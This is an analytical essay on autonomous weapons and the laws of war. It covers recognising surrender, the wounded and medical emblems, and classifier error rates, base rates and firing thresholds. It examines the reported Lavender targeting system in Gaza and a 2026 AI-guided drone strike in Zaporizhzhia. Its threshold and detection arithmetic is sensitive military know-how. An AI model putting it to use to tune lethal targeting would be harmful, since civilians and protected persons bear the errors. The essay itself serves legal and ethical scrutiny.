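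This refutes the claim that a machine would need to read minds, but it does not show that the list of gestures is complete or that a weapon's sensors can detect them. The ICRC notes that there is no single agreed way to surrender. For instance, Belgium, Cameroon and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

A weapon that held fire whenever it detected a white flag would usually be right under both readings of the flag, because the Hague Regulations of 1907 protect an envoy who comes forward under one to negotiate. Gestures missing from the training data are a bigger problem than the disagreement over the flag, as are signals that the weapon's sensors detect poorly or not at all. A thermal camera may barely register the colour of a cloth. Wood notes that when aircraft or ships fight beyond visual range,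 crews can announce their surrender by radio, but a weapon with only a camera would not receive the message.

Distance makes even the standard gestures hard to detect. In an image 640 pixels wide that covers 100 metres of ground, a forearm is narrower than a single pixel. If the camera always covers a strip as wide as its distance from the ground, a forearm is not about six pixels wide until the camera is 10 metres away. A munition diving at 30 metres a second covers those 10 metres in a third of a second. A sharper camera or a zoom lens would give the munition more time to detect the gesture. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) reports that low-resolution cameras on small piloted drones often make it difficult for human operators, too, to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

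Timing is also a difficulty, because a person's status can change within seconds. If the munition in the example starts its dive 300 metres away, it takes ten seconds to arrive. A soldier who drops his rifle after four seconds becomes protected while the munition is still 180 metres from him. The software would have to keep checking him throughout the dive and still be able to divert the munition. A single frame may also not be enough to distinguish surrendering from preparing to fire.

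The soldier also has to know that something is watching him. If a munition approaches silently from behind, he has no chance to signal surrender. Under Wood's reading he then remains a lawful target, just as he would if a sniper shot him without warning. Even a soldier who sees the munition coming may not know whether it is autonomous, whether its software recognises surrender or which gesture would work.

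The law requires soldiers who want protection to signal for it, but it does not require this of civilians. Article 36 worries that civilians could face the same burden in practice if armies clear zones for autonomous weapons, because anyone who remained there might have to show that they were not a target.

Crews surrendering from a vehicle present another problem, because an anti-tank munition's profile may contain only the vehicle. Wood acknowledges this challenge but does not consider it insurmountable.

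There is little published evidence in this debate that machines can recognise surrender. Wood writes that they can do so reliably and that some existing systems already can. He cites two 2015 articles about South Korean sentry guns, which reportedly can demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it, but in his footnote he writes only that these abilities "are claimed". Heller writes that existing weapons can recognise raised hands, citing an earlier article by Wood. Neither Wood nor Heller gives a measured recognition rate for surrender, and Heller's percentages are for shop goods and guns.

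Current software can easily recognise raised arms in a clear, close image, so the sentry guns may well do it. A fixed gun watching cleared ground also has a steady camera, a known distance and time to issue a warning. Even a high success rate there would be little evidence of how a small drone would perform over a wood at dusk. The useful figure would be the share of surrendering people whom a particular weapon still attacks, at the distances and in the light in which its owner intends to use it.

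### Unconscious and wounded soldiers

An unconscious man is harder for the weapon to recognise as protected than someone who is surrendering, because he gives no signal and the weapon has to infer his status from his inaction.

A wound makes a soldier hors de combat only if it leaves him unable to defend himself, so blood, a missing helmet or a limp is not enough to show that he is protected. According to the ICRC, an incapacitated person may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy's lines to find medical help. A weapon whose target profile treats movement towards its own side's troops as a threat would select the person seeking help.

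A soldier lying motionless is also hard to classify, because he may be dead, unconscious, asleep or aiming a rifle. Body heat may help to rule out death once a corpse would have had time to cool, and a clear view of a rifle pointed forwards may show that he is aiming. But a sleeping soldier and an unconscious one can produce exactly the same sensor readings, and the law permits an attack only on the sleeping one.

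Wood's main reply here is that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation had looked to him. The law expects less of a helicopter crew than of infantry in the trench below, and Wood would likewise vary the standard for an autonomous weapon's user with the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting.

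The rule works as a defence of a commander who could not have known more, but it does not make the weapon any better at recognising the wounded. It could also reward ignorance, because an autonomous weapon's information depends partly on which camera and software somebody chose to buy, whereas a pilot's depends largely on speed and distance. If users had fewer duties when their weapons detected less, a state could reduce its obligations by buying cheaper sensors.

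Wood disputes this conclusion. He writes that a weapon's limitations determine where it may be used, and do not excuse its user. He still allows that a highly limited weapon might be lawful in a critical mission, after weighing military necessity against proportionality. But the proportionality rule in Protocol I mentions only harm to civilians, so it is unclear how much a wounded soldier would count in that calculation.

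Article 40 of the Protocol prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that anti-personnel autonomous weapons may violate this rule if they cannot recognise surrender or incapacity, especially in swarms, where later munitions may strike people whom earlier ones have wounded. Wood comes close to agreeing, concluding that all autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal way to recognise people who are hors de combat, unless the user deploys them so that the problem cannot arise. His example is a single strike, in which the weapon cannot return to kill those it has wounded. Such a strike could still hit someone whom an artillery shell wounded an hour earlier.

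For wars in which fighters do not wear uniforms, Wood recommends that autonomous weapons hold fire until someone commits a hostile act. Extending this rule to uniformed soldiers would solve much of the problem, because a weapon that attacked only people who were firing would spare almost everyone who was unconscious, most people who were surrendering and most medics. It would also spare soldiers who were marching, digging or asleep, all of whom it could lawfully attack. Armies would lose much of the benefit of attacking first, so they are unlikely to adopt the rule generally.

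Because of these difficulties, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats this view and asks states to ban such weapons. The argument is strongest for mobile weapons that search a large area for anyone in uniform, and weaker for a sentry gun that demands surrender and waits.

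### Medics and protected emblems

Medics may be the hardest people for a uniform detector to classify correctly. They wear the same clothes as the soldiers around them, move with them and may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. They are usually distinguished by an armband with a red cross, red crescent or red crystal, the three emblems that the Geneva Conventions and their protocols reserve for this purpose. The armband is illegible from a height at which a forearm is narrower than a pixel. Some armies also have medics cover their emblems to avoid revealing a unit's position. These medics remain protected, because the emblem only makes their status visible, but software that relies on it will not recognise them.

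Emblems on ambulances, hospitals and tents are far larger, and Just Security argues that the main obstacle to recognising them is that nobody has required it. The US Defense Department requires a legal review of autonomous weapons, but it does not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers and other humanitarian actors, and it has no clear standard for measuring whether the software does. According to Just Security, emblems "appear to be absent" from the data used to train military models, or the models treat them as background. Military testers therefore do not check whether the software recognises the emblems.

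The word "appear" is needed because outsiders cannot inspect most military training data. Published research does fit the pattern, since the military detector that Shuvo and colleagues trained had no category for medics. It is also easier to confirm that there is no formal requirement than to find out what secret data contains, and the lack of a requirement is enough to show that the department has not made emblem recognition a priority.

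Just Security proposes pass-or-fail tests in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before using a system, commanders would also have to confirm that its testers had taken account of local aid organisations and civilian conditions. The ICRC could help by setting standards for training data. Just Security calls emblem recognition an achievable first step, which seems right for a large emblem in daylight. The designs are simple, standardised and high-contrast, much like the road signs that cars already recognise. If a targeting system misses a red cross several metres wide on a hospital roof, it probably wasn't trained to recognise the emblem.

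Aid workers are harder to recognise because their work can resemble military activity. They travel in organised convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk regularly to armed groups to keep their staff safe. Many display their organisation's logo, but there are a great many such logos, and they lack the special legal status of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza despite its visible markings. Darkness or dirt can hide any marking, thermal cameras may not show it, and an enemy may misuse it. Most civilians have no emblem, so even if a weapon recognised emblems perfectly, their safety would depend on its other software.

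Whether poor recognition comes from neglect or from the difficulty of the task therefore depends on the person to be protected. Developers could greatly improve the recognition of large emblems with data and tests that cost little by military standards. Poor recognition of surrender is also partly due to neglect, since an army can film its own soldiers raising their hands, dropping rifles and climbing out of vehicles in many kinds of light. It could also film them pretending to be wounded, but this would not help a weapon tell an unconscious soldier from a sleeping one if the two look the same. More pictures would hardly help it tell a lookout from a civilian, because a man calling a mortar crew can look the same as a man calling his sister.

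## Error rates, base rates and the decision to fire

### One classifier, one threshold

The same confidence scores and threshold determine whom an autonomous weapon attacks and whom it spares, so hitting targets and sparing civilians can look like a single task. A classifier that separated fighters from civilians perfectly would do both.

In practice the scores overlap, so some civilians score higher than some fighters. Engineers plot the results as a curve, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nobody exceeds it and both rates are zero. As the operator lowers the threshold, the curve climbs steeply at first, because the highest scores belong mostly to fighters. It then flattens as civilians make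 up more of the people newly above the threshold, and ends in the top right corner, where the weapon attacks everyone.

A better classifier has an ROC curve that lies closer to the top left corner. The operator can use the improvement to attack more fighters at the same false-positive rate, or fewer civilians at the same true-positive rate. On this view, neither hitting fighters nor sparing civilians is the harder task, since both rates describe the same classifier.

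A firing threshold can separate lawful targets from people the weapon must spare only if the weapon's score tracks the legal difference between them. A weapon that recognises only uniforms gives a surrendering soldier the same score as one who is fighting, so no threshold can separate them. A threshold works better for civilians, because a good classifier scores most of them below most fighters. But the curve of error rates at different thresholds doesn't show how many civilians the weapon will examine or how bad it is to attack one.

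### Why a 10% error rate can mean mostly civilians

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 100 are fighters whom the law permits an attacker to target. A system with a 90% true-positive rate and a 10% false-positive rate scans everyone. It flags 90 of the fighters and 990 of the 9,900 civilians as targets. Only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged are fighters, a precision of 8.3%.

The general formula follows from the same counting. Let *r* be the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Of *N* people, *rN* are fighters, and the system flags *trN* of them. The other (1 − *r*)*N* are civilians, and it flags *f*(1 − *r*)*N* of those. Precision is the fighters' share of everyone flagged, and *N* cancels out:

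precision = *tr* / (*tr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. It is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of fighters per civilian:

odds among people flagged = odds among everyone × *t*/*f*

The likelihood ratio, *t*/*f*, is how many times more likely the system is to flag a given fighter than a given civilian. Here it is 9. The town has 1 fighter for every 99 civilians, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 fighters for every 99 civilians among the people flagged, or 1 for every 11.

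At a 1% base rate, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Reaching 90% precision, or odds of 9 to 1, requires a likelihood ratio of 891. If the system still flags 90% of fighters, its false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.1%, a hundredth of what it was. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict rare violence, derives the same limit and notes that it applies to human judgement as much as to neural networks. Even 50% precision requires a likelihood ratio of 99 at this base rate.

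Raising the threshold reduces the number of civilians wrongly identified as fighters, but it also makes the system miss many more fighters. The table assumes that the scores of fighters and civilians follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the example's rates of 90% and 10%. The other rows show higher thresholds on the same system.

| False-positive rate | Fighters flagged (of 100) | Civilians flagged (of 9,900) | Precision |
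|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 59 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| About 0.02% | 16 | 2 | 90% |

When nine in ten of the people flagged are fighters, the system misses 84 of the 100 fighters. An army that wants both 90% precision and a 90% true-positive rate needs a much better classifier. These figures assume that scores follow bell curves. Real scores may not, especially at the extreme ends of the distributions, which matter most here.

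Suppose half of the 10,000 people are fighters. The original system, at its original threshold, flags 4,500 fighters and 500 civilians, so its precision is 90%. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of fighters and civilians could truthfully advertise that figure, but it would be badly misleading in the town with 100 fighters.

The imbalance reverses when fighters outnumber civilians. Among 9,900 fighters and 100 civilians, the system would miss 990 fighters and flag 10 civilians, so most of its errors would be missed targets. At equal error rates, the larger group accounts for more of the errors. Base rates therefore make sparing civilians the harder task where civilians outnumber fighters, which is usually the case where the two are mixed, but not in a trench or on the open sea.

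The same arithmetic applies to vehicles. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, describes a hypothetical drone that correctly identifies 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it flies over 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, it will on average flag about 10 of each. With 1,000 buses it would flag about 100 of them, but the 99% would not change, because it measures only how well the drone finds armoured vehicles.

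### How errors accumulate

A loitering munition meets more civilians the longer it stays in the air. If each encounter carries the same independent chance *f* of a wrongful attack, the chance of getting through *n* encounters without one is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a 1% false-positive rate and 200 civilians, this comes to 0.99^200, or about 13%. The system would probably flag at least one civilian, and on average it would flag two. To have a 90% chance of sparing all 200, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. (Measuring a rate that small is a problem in itself.)

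A single expendable munition explodes when it attacks, so 200 encounters can lead to at most one attack. The calculation fits a reusable drone, a sentry gun or a large batch of munitions better. But a single munition that is still searching after many encounters has had many chances to attack the wrong person.

The encounters may not be independent. For a fixed false-positive rate, positive dependence between people makes at least one false alert less likely, although Pollanen (2025) writes the opposite in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, which uses the same formula for systems that screen whole populations. In an extreme case, the software always classifies 200 farm workers in identical green overalls alike. There is a 99% chance that it flags none of them and a 1% chance that it flags all 200, so the average is still two. Dependence makes a day without errors more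 likely, but it also makes a disaster possible, and an army that had seen only days without errors could easily mistake them for proof that the system is safe.

A camera takes many images of the same person, so a weapon that attacks as soon as one image exceeds the threshold becomes more dangerous to a civilian the longer it watches. Designers can avoid this by requiring the same result from several images. But images taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same thing, so ten of them are much weaker evidence than ten separate sightings.

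### When is firing worth the risk?

None of this settles where the threshold should be. That depends on what each outcome is worth. Let *p* be the probability that the person in view is a lawful target, *B* the value of hitting a target and *C* the cost of attacking someone the law protects, each compared with holding fire. On average, firing gains *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It is better than holding fire if

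*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a wrongful attack is as bad as a hit is good, the weapon should fire whenever what it has detected is more likely than not to be a target. If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad, *p* must exceed 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, *p* must exceed 99%. *B* includes whatever harm the target would otherwise have done. For a warship's close-in gun facing what looks like a missile, *B* may be the lives of the whole crew, so the gun can reasonably fire on weaker evidence than a drone would need to attack a sleeping man.

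The rule gives a missed target and a wrongful attack equal weight only when *B* equals *C*. Few people would accept equal weights for an ordinary soldier and a civilian, especially if the attacker can try again tomorrow. The rule also compares firing only with doing nothing. If the weapon could circle for another minute and get a clearer view, firing now must also be better than waiting.

Combining the rule with the odds formula shows how strong the evidence from the classifier has to be:

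required likelihood ratio = (*C*/*B*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a hit is good, the weapon needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 9 to justify firing where half the people are fighters, and at least 891 where only 1% are. A threshold that is right for one place can therefore be disastrous in another, even if the classifier works equally well in both.

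A confidence score does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose a network learned from equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and its 90% scores are right nine times in ten on that mix. A 90% score then has a likelihood ratio of 9. In the town with 100 fighters, a person who receives that score has only an 8.3% chance of being a fighter. Engineers can correct for this if they know the base rate, but the network cannot estimate it from a picture of one person.

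### How much doubt does the law allow?

Taken literally, the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt would require 100% certainty that a person was not a civilian, so nobody could lawfully attack anyone. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject that reading because it contradicts what states have always done. The drafters of the Protocol never settled how much doubt was too much. They rejected a Belgian and British proposal to keep the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. Under the British military manual, the presumption now applies only in cases of "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

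Schmitt and Schauss, both military lawyers, propose a formula for thinking about the question. An attack on an uncertain target is lawful when

*V*(desired effect) × *P*(desired effect) > *V*(unintended harm) × *P*(unintended harm)

where *V* stands for value and *P* for probability. They split the probabilities further. To achieve the desired effect, the attacker must have identified the target correctly, the weapon must kill or damage it, and this must bring about the result the attacker wants. Unintended harm requires a misidentification and a weapon that works. For an attack on a person, the chance that the weapon kills is usually the same on both sides and cancels. If the target's death is certain to have the desired effect, what remains is *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, the firing rule above.

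The last factor can matter a good deal. Suppose killing an insurgent commander has only a 50% chance of disrupting his group, because a capable deputy may take over. That halves *B*. If *B* and *C* were equal before, the required probability rises from 50% to 67%.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formula mechanically, since nobody can put an exact number on the value of an attack. They mean it as an aid to a commander's judgement in the circumstances. An autonomous weapon needs a definite threshold, and whoever sets it decides in advance how much doubt is acceptable about everyone the weapon may encounter.

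More seriously, if the value of hitting a senior commander were 19 times the harm of wrongly killing a civilian, their formula would permit an attack on someone with slightly more than a 5% chance of being that commander. Schmitt and Schauss accept that an attack on a very valuable target may be justified despite a significant risk of misidentification, though they agree that speculation is never enough. But if an attacker could aim at a person who was probably a civilian, little would seem to be left of the presumption of civilian status. The proportionality rule allows such weighing only for harm to bystanders.

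Two of the scholars they discuss limit this kind of trade-off. Geoffrey Corn borrows standards of evidence from American constitutional law. He requires only reasonable suspicion for obvious military targets, but a preponderance of the evidence (usually, more likely than not) for attacking a civilian who may be participating directly in hostilities. Adil Haque sets a stricter minimum. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected. Above this minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because Haque thinks it is worse to kill an innocent person than to spare a dangerous one who may kill an innocent person.

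Haque's approach fits the presumption better. In the terms used here, the weapon would fire only if *p* exceeded both a fixed minimum and *C*/(*B* + *C*). Even a minimum of 50% would rule out the system in the first row of the table, however valuable the target.

Choosing the threshold may also be a legal duty. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the Article 57 duty to verify targets includes measuring a system's errors and deciding how closely a person must match its criteria. In his example, anyone who matches every criterion has a 99% probability of being a target, but only half of all targets match them all. Relaxing the requirement would find more targets and wrongly flag more civilians. The commander has to quantify both effects before deciding whether a stricter setting is feasible. Wolf adds that halving the errors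 of a system that is wrong about two in ten of its targets saves far more people than halving those of a system that is wrong about one in a hundred, so the law may require a costly improvement to the first system but not the second.

### What Lavender's reported 10% error means

The best-known error rate in this debate comes from a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. In *Lavender*, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported on software of that name that Israel had used in Gaza, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system that rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army approved automatic adoption of the system's lists after a check found it 90% accurate.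 From then on, they said, they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and says that no one can be treated as a target solely because they are listed in it. The IDF says a human analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

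That last denial is difficult to reconcile with an Israeli officer's February 2023 presentation. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the officer, who was head of data science at Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation is good evidence that such a tool existed, but it doesn't show how carefully officers checked its results two years later. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

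Neither Israeli statement gives an error rate, so the 90% figure depends on Abraham's sources. Commentators have described it in incompatible ways. Responsible Statecraft wrote of a "10% false positive rate", while Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* called it a 90% success rate in identifying militants, which sounds like a true-positive rate.

Abraham reports that intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The 90% is therefore the system's precision, and the remaining 10% is the share of selected people who were selected wrongly. This check cannot measure the true-positive rate, because nobody examined the militants the system had missed.

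The size of the list confirms this reading. A 10% false-positive rate across Gaza's population would have put well over 200,000 civilians on the list, about six times as many people as it contained.

The actual false-positive rate would have been far lower. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The IDF says that Hamas has "tens of thousands of militants". If there were 40,000 in Gaza, the system would have found 83% of them and wrongly selected about 0.16% of everyone else, or one person in 600. That would make it a very good classifier by the standards of the detectors described earlier, but it would still have marked 3,700 people for attack by mistake.

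Even the 0.16% figure makes the system look better than it is, because much of the population is small children and others whom no sensible system would mistake for militants. If only 500,000 residents were men of plausible fighting age, and all the errors fell on them, the false-positive rate for the civilians among them would be about 0.8%, or one in 125. A developer can make a false-positive rate look smaller by including more people who are easy to classify.

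Wolf, like some journalists, confuses the false positive rate with the share of selections that are wrong. He correctly defines the false positive rate as the share of non-targets who are classified as targets. But when he discusses a group whose members have a 99% chance of being targets, he gives its false positive rate as 1 in 100, which is the share of wrong selections. The difference matters to a commander because the share of wrong selections changes with the base rate.

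There are reasons to doubt that 90% of the people attacked on the basis of such a list would have been lawful targets. The check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the people checking the sample defined affiliation as loosely, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

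The threshold also varied. An officer told Abraham that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The people added by a lower threshold are less likely to be militants than those already on the list, so a precision measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one. In the earlier table, lowering the threshold so that the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1% adds 29 fighters and 89 civilians, which means only about a quarter of the people added are fighters.

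Abraham's sources described tracking the people on the list by phone, although phones in Gaza often changed hands. One officer said most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to someone else, such as a son or older brother. If a list is 90% right and the tracking independently finds the right person 90% of the time, only 81% of strikes are aimed at a militant.

Some of the system's methods may also have made its errors hard to measure. Human Rights Watch concludes that the tool in the presentation used positive-unlabelled learning, in which software learns from known examples of one category and many people whose category is unknown. The software identifies characteristics that known militants share, then searches for them in everyone else. A newly flagged man may be a militant unknown to the army or a civilian with similar habits. Without a set of confirmed civilians, developers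 cannot directly calculate a false-positive rate, which may be why the army checked a sample of the results instead.

The characteristics can be ordinary. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200 suggests several, including frequent changes of phone or address and membership of a chat group with a known militant. Pollanen gives an example of how innocent people can match many such indicators by chance. If there are 1,000 indicators and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, the chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about one in 30 decillion (a decillion is a 1 followed by 33 zeros). But the chance of matching any 15 or more is about 0.023%, enough to flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. Real indicators are not independent, so these exact numbers would not apply to Gaza.

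Human Rights Watch also makes the legal objection that assigning every resident a degree of suspicion creates a presumption that people may be military targets, when the law presumes that they are civilians. The ratings alone don't do this, since a low score could confirm that someone is a civilian. The objection is much stronger if officers treat a high score as enough to justify an attack, because the person then loses protection without anyone having resolved the doubt about their status.

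### Can intelligence and choice of area raise the base rate?

Defenders of these weapons can reasonably object to the example of the town that no competent commander would send an anti-personnel weapon to scan 10,000 people at random. He would use it where intelligence had located enemy fighters and few civilians remained, and the base rate might then be 50% or higher. The IDF similarly says that its software only directs an analyst to people who merit further investigation.

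Trumbull applies this reasoning to the drone that mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The commander could fly it at night and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are likely to be parked. Keeping away from schools raises the base rate by removing buses from the drone's view. Flying at night mainly lowers *C*, since a parked bus is probably empty. Both measures are sensible if the 99% and 10% figures come from night tests.

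The reply is mathematically sound and may be decisive in a desert or at sea, but it is weaker where civilians remain. When the share of fighters in the town rises from 1% to 50%, precision rises from 8.3% to 90%, but the number of civilians flagged falls only from 990 to 500. Precision improves mostly because there are more fighters to hit, and each civilian still has a 10% chance of being flagged. The commander's choice of place therefore protects civilians only if fewer of them are there.

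A commander also has to know how many civilians are present. In Gaza, the Israeli military used mobile phone locations to monitor how much of the population had left each of 620 blocks. Human Rights Watch also found data that the military had apparently published by mistake, with population figures matching a ten-year-old census, but could not confirm what the data was for. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and bombing had damaged the phone network, so a family whose phones had died could appear to have left. A commander relying on such a count might believe that the base rate of combatants was high in places where civilians remained but their phones no longer worked.

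The base rate can change after launch, too. Suppose an area contains 100 fighters and 100 civilians when the commander activates the weapon, and 900 displaced civilians then walk through it. With the original error rates, precision falls from 90% to 47%.

Prior intelligence about a particular person avoids some of these difficulties if it is independent of the software's evidence. If a list has a precision of 90% and an analyst applies a separate test with a likelihood ratio of 9, precision rises to nearly 99%. But if the software flagged a man because of a phone call and the analyst checks the result by reading the record of that call, the probability that he was listed correctly should hardly change. Checking the person's sex helps only slightly more. If half of the people wrongly listed were women, removing them would raise precision from 90% to about 95%, but every man listed by mistake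 would remain.

Accounts differ on how much independent checking took place in Gaza. The IDF requires it, but Abraham's sources say they mostly did not do it for junior militants. The Jerusalem Post describes a debate among senior Israeli officers over the quality of intelligence gathered by AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny. This suggests that some insiders shared the doubts of outside critics, though it does not establish which account is right.

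Choosing an area without civilians also does not protect soldiers who are hors de combat, and they are most numerous where the fighting has been heaviest. Suppose 100 enemy soldiers remain in a trench after an attack and 30 of them are incapacitated. A weapon that recognises only uniforms cannot tell these 30 from the others (its likelihood ratio is 1), so its precision cannot rise above 70% at any threshold.

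## Bystanders and the proportionality judgement

A weapon that never mistook a civilian for a target could still kill bystanders with its blast and fragments. To meet the duties of proportionality and precautions, an attacker has to know, or reasonably estimate, who will be near the explosion.

### One target, every bystander

A weapon needs to find only one target to hit one, but sparing bystanders requires someone to account for every person the explosion could reach. In logic, "the weapon has found a tank here" is an existential claim, which a single tank can make true. "Everyone within the weapon's effects is accounted for" is a universal claim, so it is false if even one child has been overlooked.

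Even if a detector is equally good at finding tanks and people, it can be much less likely to find every civilian than to find at least one tank. Suppose five tanks and five civilians are on a stretch of road, and the detector has an independent 60% chance of finding each of them. The chance that it finds at least one tank is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%, but the chance that it finds all five civilians is 0.6^5, or about 8%. To have a 99% chance of finding all five, it would need a 99.8% chance of finding each one.

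Some people are also where no detector can find them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone is in a yard, and the software finds a person there 80% of the time. If it finds nobody, the chance that someone is there falls to about 17%. But if there is a 50% chance that someone is inside the house and the camera cannot see through the roof, the chance stays at 50% however good the software is.

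This contrast between hitting and sparing has limits. An attacker who must destroy every rocket launcher before any of them fires also has to find them all. Sometimes a single fact shows that no bystanders are nearby, as when a ship's crew knows that no other vessel is within ten kilometres. A smaller warhead reduces the area that must be checked, because effects that reach 10 metres cover a twenty-fifth of the area of effects that reach 50. Because the law permits some incidental harm, a sound estimate of the civilians present can replace a complete count.

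*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents analysed by CNA, a US research organisation. It reports that in about half of the incidents, US forces in Afghanistan had attacked civilians whom they mistook for the enemy, though they had assumed that civilians were being harmed during attacks on valid targets. Perfect target recognition could have prevented those mistaken attacks, but it would have done little for the people harmed in the other half of the incidents.

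Lewis and Ilachinski found that harm to bystanders was usually unanticipated, so commanders had not knowingly accepted it. Civilians were unseen inside buildings or vehicles, or they moved into the area after planners had assessed it. In other cases the weapon missed, its effects spread further than expected, or the strike set off a secondary explosion. People chose the targets in these incidents, so the findings do not measure how autonomous weapons perform. But an autonomous weapon's camera, like a drone pilot's, cannot see people under a roof.

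### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. A same-day news report, РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені*, gave a toll of two dead and nine injured. The death toll later rose to three.

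In August the New York Times reported that an AI system had selected the drone's final target. Its sources were Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this and other Molniya drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their evidence. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage, which are small computers that cost a few hundred dollars.

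Ukrainian officials said the data on the module was not encrypted. Experts could view stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed the kinds of targets the system had been trained to recognise and attack.

According to the investigators, operators programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station, and the software selected a target once the drone was close. They believe it chose the station's propane tanks, but the drone never reached them. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that it hit a wall and exploded, scattering fragments.

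These findings come from one side in the war, but the Times confirmed part of them. Its reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the module inside each, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. A missing antenna alone would not prove that the attack was autonomous, because pilots steer some drones in this war through a fibre-optic cable. But together with the terrain images and the recognition code, it makes an autonomous attack the most likely explanation. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians.

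If the investigators are right, the software may have correctly recognised the propane tanks it was trained to find, and three people died because the drone hit a wall on the way. A more accurate detector would not have saved them. Better navigation might have, although a direct hit on the propane could also have killed more people.

The reported findings concern the objects the software was trained to attack and do not establish whether it also checked for people. Even if it had checked around the tanks, it might not have checked the place where the drone exploded. Without a radio link, nobody could have called off the attack after noticing someone there.

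People, not software, decided to attack a petrol station. Whether it was a military objective depends on how it was being used, for instance to supply fuel to the army. If it was not, the strike violated the duty of distinction regardless of any bystanders. If it was, the planners still had to expect customers and staff at a city petrol station, which they could have done without image recognition.

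### How planners estimate civilian harm

Some armed forces use a formal procedure, called collateral damage estimation, to predict how many civilians a strike will harm. The basic steps are similar across these forces.

Planners first work out how far the weapon's blast and fragments can kill or injure people, then add a margin because the weapon may not land exactly where they aim it.

They then identify the structures within that distance. A concrete wall may stop fragments, while a brick house may collapse on the people inside. Fuel or ammunition may explode and extend the danger well beyond the weapon's range.

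Planners next estimate how many people are present. They can count the people they see, but for buildings they use typical population densities for each type of building and time of day. For example, a school may be empty at night but hold hundreds of people in the morning.

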